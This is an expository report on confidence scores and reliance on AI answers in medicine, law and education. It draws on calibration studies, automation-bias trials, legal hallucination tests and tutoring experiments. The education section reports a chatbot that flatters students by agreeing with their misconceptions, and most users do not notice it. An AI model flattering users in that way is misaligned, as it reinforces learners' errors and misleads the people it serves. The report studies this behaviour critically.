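**Friction**, such as making people open the source before they can copy a dose, forces a check that most would skip. It may have limited effect, since many people in the experiment on sources opened a link and still answered wrongly. It would probably work better if the link opened at the sentence giving the dose and the patients it applies to. Friction on every answer would waste time and might teach people to click through it. Friction only on low scores would miss mistakes with high scores, which made up 20 of the 60 errors in the earlier invented test of 200 answers. It makes more sense to add friction according to how much harm a mistake could do.

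**Training** can backfire if it only explains how the system works. Li and Aral tested the explanation that Google gives with its AI Overviews, which mentions their limitations but also describes how "high quality web results" reduce them. On average, the explanation changed neither trust nor willingness to share the answers, but it increased both among people who had never used generative AI. Training that shows doctors the system's real mistakes, such as giving the 200 mg dose without its condition, seems more promising, but it needs its own trial. According to Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, findings are mixed on methods for encouraging appropriate reliance, including introductory training and information about accuracy.

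Feedback on past accuracy could teach users what a label means. For example, a hospital could tell its doctors each month that 45 of the last 50 graded answers marked "usually right" were right. However, one memorable mistake could put people off a system that is still better than their alternatives. User ratings are not a safe substitute for expert grading. Li and Aral displayed made-up percentages of users who had found an answer helpful, and people trusted answers with high percentages more than those with low ones.

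These remedies don't help much if people can't find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. If the doctors in the invented trial could send every rejected answer to a pharmacist who is right 98% of the time, the same indicator would raise their accuracy from 86% to 92%. The trial should therefore give participants the same help they will have at work, whether that is a pharmacist, the full drug label or nothing.

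## Medicine: clinicians and patients

A calibration test counts a wrong visiting hour and a wrong drug dose as one mistake each, although only the dose is likely to hurt anyone. A medical answer can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out, and a right answer can become wrong when a guideline changes. A doctor can check a dose against the drug label and the patient's notes, but most patients wouldn't know what to check.

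### Calibration on medical questions

The review *Large language models in healthcare* reports that only a minority of studies measured calibration. In one that did, *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and then asked each model to rate its certainty in its answer from 0 to 100.

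| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

The average ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. With only 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of 0.02 to 0.04. Calibration on skin conditions may therefore be close to perfect, but the error for preventive medicine is probably too large to be due to chance.

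A model can have a low ECE and still be about as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 older models on 655 licensing exam questions, each in three wordings. On average, the models were 76.1% confident when they were right and 74.4% confident when they were wrong. GPT-4o, one of the most accurate, averaged 64% when right and 59% when wrong, and the small Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong. These differences were too small for a doctor to use the confidence scores to decide which answers to check.

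Newer models do better. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano on 1,373 medical questions. Some of the questions omit the right option, and others have no known answer.

| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
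| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5's average confidence was 6.3 points above its accuracy. This gap accounts for its whole expected calibration error (ECE), so the model was overconfident at practically every confidence level. Platt scaling can largely correct this. The model's failure to recognise almost half of the unanswerable questions is harder to fix, and a RAG system faces a similar situation whenever its search misses the relevant guideline.

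These three studies used exam questions and gave the models no documents, so a builder would have to repeat them with retrieved text. This is particularly important because Ozaki and colleagues found that irrelevant documents can raise a model's confidence on medical questions without making it more accurate. Real questions also often lack the facts needed to answer them, which exam questions usually include. TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* describes a hospital study in which models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had full information about the patient. But more than 80% of the time, they failed to produce an adequate list of the conditions a doctor should consider.

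### The chance of a mistake and the harm it does

*First, do NOHARM* measured how much harm wrong answers could do. Its 100 cases are based on questions that doctors sent to specialists, and each has ten variants with details that should not change the advice. Three physicians rated how appropriate each plausible action was and how much harm would follow from doing it wrongly or leaving it out. A mistake counted as severe only if all three rated it severe.

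The researchers tested 20 language models and four medical RAG tools. Following the systems' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the RAG tools did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. *IatroBench* found the same imbalance in all six models tested. On its harm scale from 0 to 4, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for bad advice.

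The grading program in *First, do NOHARM* often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it, so the true share of omissions may be lower. Even so, confidence marks on individual claims would probably miss most of the severe errors. An answer could show 99% confidence beside every claim and still fail to mention that a patient with asthma should not take the drug.

The study weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. In an invented example, advice about a moisturiser has a 30% chance of being wrong, but the harm would be mild. A starting dose has a 5% chance of being wrong, but the harm would be severe. Multiplying chance by weight gives an expected harm of 0.3 for the moisturiser and 1.2 for the dose, so a pharmacist with time to check only one answer should check the dose.

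Multiplying the chance of a mistake by its likely severity helps in deciding what to check first, but the display should show doctors the two separately. A doctor should look for another answer if the first is probably wrong, and verify it if it is probably right but a mistake would be severe. The doctor can't tell from a single combined number which of these applies.

The threshold for answering also depends on how severe the harm could be. If the three weights represent how bad a wrong answer is relative to how good a right one is, the earlier rule for when to answer gives thresholds of 50%, 89% and 96%. But the researchers chose the weights because they produced stable rankings of the models. They did not measure whether severe harm is 24 times as bad as mild harm, so a hospital should ask its own pharmacists and doctors to set the weights.

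Refusing to answer can also do harm. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the cases, more than following the advice of any of the systems. A doctor who gets no answer will usually look elsewhere, but a patient who can't get an appointment may well do nothing.

### Doctors who see wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

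The doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. They also put the right diagnosis first less often (76.1% against 90.5%). Because the advice contained errors in only half of the cases, the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points, twice the average. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better on their own.

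A second trial tested something close to a confidence indicator. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

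This trial is the best evidence so far that an indicator can help doctors, but it probably overstates the benefit in normal use. Half of the cases had wrong advice, far more than on a ward, so there were more mistakes for warnings to catch and fewer chances for false alarms to do damage. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than the errors that models tend to share. Because the doctors saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, the trial can't show which of them helped.

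Doctors can also rely on AI too little. *First, do NOHARM* includes a randomised study in which 101 American doctors wrote treatment plans for six cases each. They used conventional resources for two cases, a chat with GPT-5.4 for two, and anything they liked for two. Plans written with access to AI were better than those written with conventional resources, but worse than those of many AI systems working alone. The doctors often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 gave them. If they had adopted all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4's own answers.

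An indicator that makes doctors more suspicious could therefore prevent some harmful actions but cause more omissions. A checklist of recommended actions that the doctor has not yet addressed might help more than a score, although the study did not test one.

### Patients

Patients have more trouble telling good advice from bad. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, a very old model, answer 150 questions from an online medical service. Four physicians graded its answers, and 44% fell into the low-accuracy group. In the main experiment, 96 people without medical expertise each read ten answers without knowing their source.

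| Answer | Rated valid | Trust (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

People were about as willing to follow inaccurate answers as accurate ones, with no statistically significant differences. However, the participants only imagined being the patient, and the low-accuracy answers included some that the physicians had mostly marked "maybe". The doctors' answers were also short forum replies, which people found harder to understand. In a separate experiment, people correctly guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer only about half the time.

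Newer models give better answers, but those answers can still be unsafe. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which 5% to 13% of the responses to 222 patient questions were unsafe, depending on the model.

Even good advice may not reach the patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the web before answering. A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

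When the models received the whole scenario directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. These people were no better than the fourth group at choosing an action and were worse at naming conditions.

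In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models' replies still included a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but people often left it out of their final answer. The replies suggested 2.2 conditions on average, only a third of them relevant, and people were barely better than chance at picking the right ones. Command R+ gave a relevant condition most often, but its users did no better than users of the other models. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the same model's advice to one was to seek emergency care and to the other was to lie down in a dark room.

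The models date from 2024, and current ones may be better at drawing out details through questions. But the study exposes a problem with any score tested on complete descriptions. The score may be accurate for the full scenario and much too high for the message a patient actually types. Sampling several answers to that message won't reveal a symptom the patient forgot to mention. A system for patients should therefore prompt them for important missing details before it computes a score, and the builder should test it on patients' own messages.

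Simulated patients are a poor substitute for real people. When Bean and colleagues had language models play the patients, the models chose the right action 57.3% of the time, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult.

### The FDA's position

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the conditions for exclusion. The FDA published this revised guidance on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out that the 6 January text never specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner said the guidance was meant to promote AI innovation.

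The law sets four conditions. The first is that the software must not analyse medical images or signals, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The second and third concern the medical information it uses and its role in supporting a health professional's decisions. The fourth, which matters most for confidence indicators, is that the software must let the professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The National Law Review adds that the software should present relevant patient information, including what is unknown.

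A confidence score probably does little to meet the fourth condition. "97%" beside a dose shows how often similar answers were right, but gives no reason to think this one is. The doctor needs the passage from the drug label, its date and the missing facts about the patient. A prominent score could even work against the condition if it encourages doctors to accept the dose without reading the passage.

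The exclusion covers only software for health professionals. The FDA's policies on device software still apply to patient and caregiver products that meet the definition of a device. The CITI Program, a training provider, describes decision support for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory". A hospital that opens its doctors' system to patients may therefore change the system's legal status as well as the accuracy of its scores.

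### A display for the labetalol question

Suppose the doctor in Ohio asks the hospital's system for the starting dose of labetalol tablets. With the costs from the earlier referral example, the system should refer any dose that scores below 95% to a pharmacist. It would therefore refer the answer that scored 91% in the example of combining signals.

The system can first ask for details that could change the dose, such as the patient's age and whether they are coming off the injection. The doctor replies that the patient is 45 and has never had the injection. If the builder has included missing details as a signal, the score could now rise to 97%, and the system would show the answer. In the display below, the wording, date and test results are invented, but the dose is from the US label.

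| Part of the display | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Dose | Start labetalol tablets at 100 mg twice daily. |
| Not known | You have not said whether the patient has asthma, heart failure or heart block, or takes other drugs for blood pressure. |
| Source | US drug label, revised March 2026. No newer version found today. The excerpt includes the dose and the patients it applies to. |
| Confidence in the dose | Pharmacists checked 500 answers with scores like this one, and 485 were right. |
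| If the dose is wrong | Serious harm is possible. |
| Help | Send the question, the excerpt and the patient's details to a pharmacist. |

The test result is compatible with a true accuracy of 95% to 98%, so it only just justifies showing the answer. It also applies only to the dose. Asthma normally rules out labetalol, so even a correct dose could be dangerous for a patient with asthma. The missing facts therefore appear directly below the dose, where a hurried doctor is most likely to see them.

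Some questions should go to the pharmacist whatever their score. For example, the manufacturer may have replaced the label since the last test, two current labels may still disagree after the doctor has given every detail, or the patient may belong to a group on which nobody has tested the score, such as pregnant women.

A patient is more likely to ask whether the 200 mg on the packet is too much. The system can't tell whether the doctor raised the dose on purpose, and a 97% score calculated from doctors' questions doesn't apply to a patient's message. The system should explain that the usual starting dose is 100 mg but that doctors often have good reasons to prescribe more, advise the patient not to change the dose alone, and give the pharmacist's number. It should also ask about asthma and fainting, because patients know whether they have these problems but may not realise they matter.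 If the patient has fainted or is struggling to breathe, the system should direct them to emergency care without waiting for a score.

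## Law: lawyers, courts and people without a lawyer

A legal answer can cite a real rule, quote it word for word and still be wrong for the person who asked. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. A system that answers yes can cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which sets a 30-day limit, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

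### Why one score fits law badly

Like the 200 mg dose of labetalol, the 30-day answer comes from a good source whose conditions don't fit the situation. This can happen in more ways in law. A later court may have overruled the cited case, or the case may come from a state whose rulings don't bind the court in question. The quoted words may come from a dissenting judge, or from the court's description of the losing party's argument.

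The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of the 2,203 cases in the database in October 2026 (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. A lawyer can't tell from a single confidence score of 80% whether to check that the case exists, read it more closely or look for later rulings.

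Some legal questions also have no settled answer, for instance when two federal appeals courts have ruled in opposite ways. A score of 50% could then mean that the search went badly, or that it went well and the courts disagree. The lawyer should keep searching in the first case, but prepare to argue the point and warn the client in the second. The score is clearer if the answer itself describes the state of the law ("courts disagree") and the score gives only the chance that this description is right. Experts who grade the test answers must then accept "unsettled" as the right answer when the law is unsettled.

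Calling a legal question unsettled can itself be a research mistake. The research tool Lexis+ AI once answered that a federal appeals court had not definitively ruled on the standard of causation for a type of employment claim. The court had ruled on it, in a case the answer cited, and the conflicting decisions were older and came from lower courts.

### A test of three research tools

That mistake comes from the best-known test of legal RAG products. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They tested them in spring 2024, so the results describe old versions.

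The researchers publicly registered 202 questions before testing. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular place or time, 22 contained a false premise and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

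| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without documents. But the last column, calculated from the others, is more relevant to a lawyer who has received a full answer. Ask Practical Law AI often declined to answer, mostly because it searches only the company's own articles about legal practice, and these refusals did not make its remaining answers more reliable.

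Magesh and colleagues traced 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations partly to authority that did not apply, such as an overruled case. One answer presented a rule about car searches as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, and several of its answers gave the opposite of what a court had decided. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, which left more room for false statements.

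### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. According to *AI on Trial*, Thomson Reuters objected that it had not designed this product for research into cases and statutes, and that the researchers should have tested the Westlaw tool. Lerner reported for Law360 that the researchers replied that the company had refused them access to that tool. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as the other two tools.

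Thomson Reuters defended its product by citing its own tests, which found about 90% accuracy on hundreds of real research questions, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Two lawyers graded each answer, and a third settled disagreements. LexisNexis also reported a lower error rate from internal research.

Both sets of figures could be right. Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions to test the advertised claim that retrieval had solved the problem. They state that their rates don't estimate how often the tools fail in ordinary use.

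Mike Dahn, who ran product management for Westlaw, makes a better objection in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), which is that a single error rate treats a wrong footnote in a correct answer like an answer that is wrong throughout. This is true, and it is also an argument against a single confidence score. But Dahn thinks wrong footnotes do little harm because researchers will notice them when they read the source, and this protects only those who read it.

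### Newer tests

In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published *VLAIR*, which compared four products with a group of lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. Vals AI reports that one product, Alexi, was accurate 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the lawyers. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that key companies did not take part and that one took part but withheld its results. Companies that expect to do badly have a reason to stay out, so the published figures may overstate how accurate the industry's products are.

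Demir's study tested what models do when the right authority is missing. Each model read a passage from a US court opinion that cited an earlier case, but the description of that case's holding (what the court decided) had been removed. The model then chose one of five possible holdings or "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

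Six language models, mostly small and cheap, picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 items. Four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, picked a wrong one in 30% to 61%. The most cautious of these, Jev, also chose "none" in 26% of the items that did contain the right holding.

Combining two models worked better than relying on one. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone picked a wrong holding in 18.4% of all items. When the system accepted its choice only if a decision model agreed, this fell to 9.4%, while the share of items sent needlessly to a person rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. If one wrong citation costs as much as *k* needless checks, the combination is worthwhile when

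$$9.4k + 12.7 < 18.4k + 3.0, \quad \text{or } k > 1.08$$

Few lawyers would put *k* that low, since a wrong citation can end in sanctions and a needless check takes minutes.

Demir also trained a small Qwen model on Jev's probabilities, without human labels. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.50 to 0.025, so a firm that can't send client documents to outside companies could get calibrated scores on its own computers. The AUROC was 0.78, so many wrong holdings still get high scores.

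The models used low reasoning settings and no search, so the results don't show how often current research products fail. Stronger models would probably do better, but Demir cites *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which found that rates of false citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1, which is no longer current, produced more false citations than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

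### A trial with law students

An error in a tool's answer harms a client only if it survives into the lawyer's work. *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial led by Daniel Schwarcz and Sam Manning and first released in 2025, measured the finished work. Law students completed six realistic assignments with Vincent AI, which is a RAG tool for lawyers, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with no AI. The first version had 127 students, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* gives 137 for the published one. (Clio sells Vincent.)

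Vincent and o1-preview both substantially improved the quality of work in four of the six assignments. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports productivity gains of 38% to 140% across five of the assignments. Work done with Vincent contained invented material about as often as work done without AI, while o1-preview added some invented material.

This is encouraging for retrieval and compatible with the high error rates Magesh and colleagues found, because students can correct a tool's mistakes before they hand in their work. But the trial didn't test how many planted wrong answers students would accept, so it can't show how much they over-relied on either tool.

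### Invented cases in court

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up and nobody had checked (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). ChatGPT could not look anything up at the time, so people sometimes treat the case as an example of a problem that retrieval has solved.

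In a 2026 British case, a senior crown prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent to the High Court, and two judges called the explanation for it "unsatisfactory". The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The number of cases per quarter fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by that date. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI tools and doesn't consider the total large.

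The fall may well be real, but a count of discovered cases can't establish it. With a few exceptions, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses errors that nobody noticed. A false description of a real case is harder to notice than a case that doesn't exist, and errors may be shifting toward false descriptions. Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) cites a federal appeals court that observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law.

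The count of documented cases also doesn't give an error rate. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, or one in 42,000. But many of the 40 million surely involved no AI, and nobody has checked the citations in most of the others. A meaningful rate would require checking every citation in a random sample of filings written with AI.

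### The duty to verify

Lawyers must read and verify every authority they cite, whatever its source. Demir cites the California appeals court's ruling in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) as support for this duty. The duty still applies when they use a respected research product. In October 2026, a federal court in *Mercante v. Tarzia* reviewed filings whose author had admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* argues that lawyers are also professionally obliged to check the other side's citations.

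A lawyer therefore can't use a confidence indicator to decide which cases to leave unread, and the vendor and its critics agree on this. Dahn writes that lawyers would have to check every answer even if only 1% contained errors, and Magesh and colleagues warn that so much checking could cancel out the time saved. An indicator can still help a lawyer decide what to read first and most closely, but a lawyer facing a deadline may treat a high score as a reason to stop checking.

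### Four marks on one answer

Separate marks make that mistake less tempting because each one describes a check the system made. Suppose a lawyer asks how long a client has to appeal after losing to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The system drafts the answer "30 days", cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) and quotes "within 30 days after entry of the judgment".

| Mark | How the system checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
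| Authority exists | It looks up the citation in a database of rules and cases. | Found |
| Quotation matches | A program compares the quotation with the official text. | Exact match |
| Passage supports the proposition | A support checker tests whether the answer follows from the passage, for this court and these facts. | No: a federal agency is a party. See Rule 4(a)(1)(B), 60 days. |
| Authority is still good law | It looks for later amendments and rulings. | In force |

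The answer is wrong even though it passes three of the four checks. An average score would hide the failure, so the system should withhold any answer that fails a check. It can then redraft the answer using the 60-day rule and run all four checks again. A separate line below the marks should show the state of the law, which here is "settled".

The third mark is the hardest to get right and most needs a tested error rate. The others have limits too. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that the rate of invented citations a checker reports depends on how complete its database is. A failed first mark should therefore read "not found in this database", since the case may be real but missing.

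A filing can pass the second check by dropping its quotation marks, even if it still misdescribes the cases. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of the firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that quotations in a filing did not exist. The lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally. With no quotations left to test, only the third check could have caught the problem.

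The fourth mark has to trace a legal rule to the case it came from. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about abortion law, it cited a case that no court had overturned and that carried the product's positive symbol. But the answer relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, perhaps because it suppressed citations to cases with a warning flag. A claim without a citation should therefore carry a visible "no authority given" label.

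### People without a lawyer

Hicks notes that most cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. This doesn't prove that they make more mistakes per filing, since there may just be many of them using AI. Research listed by Stanford HAI found signs of AI use in more than a third of civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed in two California counties in 2026.

People without a lawyer have fewer ways to check an answer. The Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, offers free tools for comparing AI output with real court records, which can help show whether a case exists. But judging whether a passage supports a claim, or whether a ruling binds the local court, takes legal knowledge that most people don't have, so the four marks would probably mean little to them.

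People without lawyers may also ask the wrong question. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that they often use everyday terms or rely on popular misconceptions, and that a model may build its answer on a mistaken premise, such as the one in "Do I have 30 days to appeal?" The tools that Magesh and colleagues tested handled false premises fairly well, but the researchers wrote those questions themselves, and a worried litigant may word them less clearly.

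Someone given a wrong deadline can lose the right to be heard. If a person who lost to a private company has 30 days to appeal and a system answers 60, the person will probably find out too late. If someone who lost to a federal agency has 60 days and the system answers 30, they might give up on day 40 with 20 days left. Before giving any deadline, a system for the public should therefore ask who the other party is, which court decided the case and when. If the answers leave doubt, it can give the shortest deadline that might apply, add that a longer one is possible, and urge the person to contact a legal aid office even if the shorter one has passed.

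Taranukhin and Shwartz propose that a test give a system no credit for how it handles a question if it presents an unsupported deadline as settled law. They also count a blanket refusal as a failure when the system could have given useful information about procedure. The time to appeal keeps running after a refusal. Demir argues that the lawyer or firm using a tool should decide how cautious it is. Someone without a lawyer can't reasonably make that choice, so the tool's builder has to make it, preferably with advice from people who run legal aid offices.

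## Education: students and teachers

Suppose a student asks a system for the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. The right answer is 2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0. If the system gives the constant as 12 instead of 13, the student could catch the mistake by substituting the point into the equation, but a student who knows how to do that may not need to ask. If the system gives the right answer, the student can copy it and still be unable to solve the next problem.

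A calibrated confidence score can help students notice that an answer may be wrong, but it does not address copying. A high score may even encourage copying by making the answer look safe.

### Learning from a chatbot that makes mistakes

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual mistakes. The 177 participants worked through practice problems and could also use an online textbook and a search engine. They could report a problem with any answer by clicking a button under it, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reporting.

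In *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens Institute of Technology, 2025), participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's mistake. They solved 25% to 30% of the practice problems correctly when the chatbot made mistakes, compared with 60% to 66% for people whose chatbot made none. Some may have noticed a mistake without reporting it, but the low accuracy suggests that most did not notice. The study was a quasi-experiment, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

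Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't work for people who know little about the subject. Others assumed the chatbot knew better. Non-native English speakers and people with less experience with chatbots were less likely to report mistakes. Accuracy fell further among women and among people who knew less about statistics. A school that tests a confidence indicator should therefore look at these groups separately.

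Students do better when they know there are mistakes to find. *VArsity* (2025) describes a class of 30 engineering students who had to find three errors in a solution by ChatGPT o1, an older model. Together they found 50 of a possible 90, but seven students found none. One student had first solved the problem alone and reached the same wrong answer as ChatGPT, so solving a problem independently doesn't always reveal the AI's mistakes.

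A chatbot can also reinforce a student's own mistake. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, 2025) compared a chatbot that agreed with novices' misconceptions with one that corrected them. People solved problems less well with the agreeable chatbot, but 71% did not notice the flattery, and they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable. The builder should therefore include students' wrong guesses in the test questions, because a confidence score that is accurate for a neutral question may be much too high when the student adds "I think the slope is 2".

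Tutoring systems differ greatly in how often they make mistakes. The University of Wollongong reports that SmartTest, a chatbot that gave law students feedback on their answers, made some inaccurate or misleading comments in 40% to 54% of conversations about problem scenarios and 6% to 27% of those about simpler questions. In the British school trial described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors found factual errors in only five of 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's model for teaching. The figures aren't directly comparable because a conversation contains several messages, but some AI tutors are now accurate enough that copying may be a bigger problem than errors.

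### Dependence on right answers

The best evidence on copying comes from a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in PNAS in 2025). In each of four mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam with very similar problems.

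During practice, the control group had only their books and notes. Other classes also had either GPT Base, an ordinary chat with GPT-4, or GPT Tutor, which used the same model with safeguards. Its prompt contained the correct solution and common student mistakes, and instructed the model to give hints without revealing the full solution. The table shows the control group's average scores and the researchers' estimates for the other two groups.

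| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and did not significantly change exam scores. Students who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, so asking them whether it helped them learn would not have revealed the harm.

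GPT-4 answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, so exam scores might have fallen because it taught students wrong methods. Comparing GPT Base with GPT Tutor can't settle this, because GPT Tutor both had the correct solutions and withheld them from students. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, tested whether students did worse on exam problems when GPT-4 had often got the matching practice problem wrong. GPT-4's logical errors clearly lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on exam scores. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and the researchers concluded that students were mainly copying.

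They estimate an exam loss of 3.5 points for problems that GPT-4 always got right, and about 5.5 points at its actual error rate. A perfectly accurate chatbot would therefore still have caused about two thirds of the loss. This share is uncertain because the 3.5 points could be due to chance.

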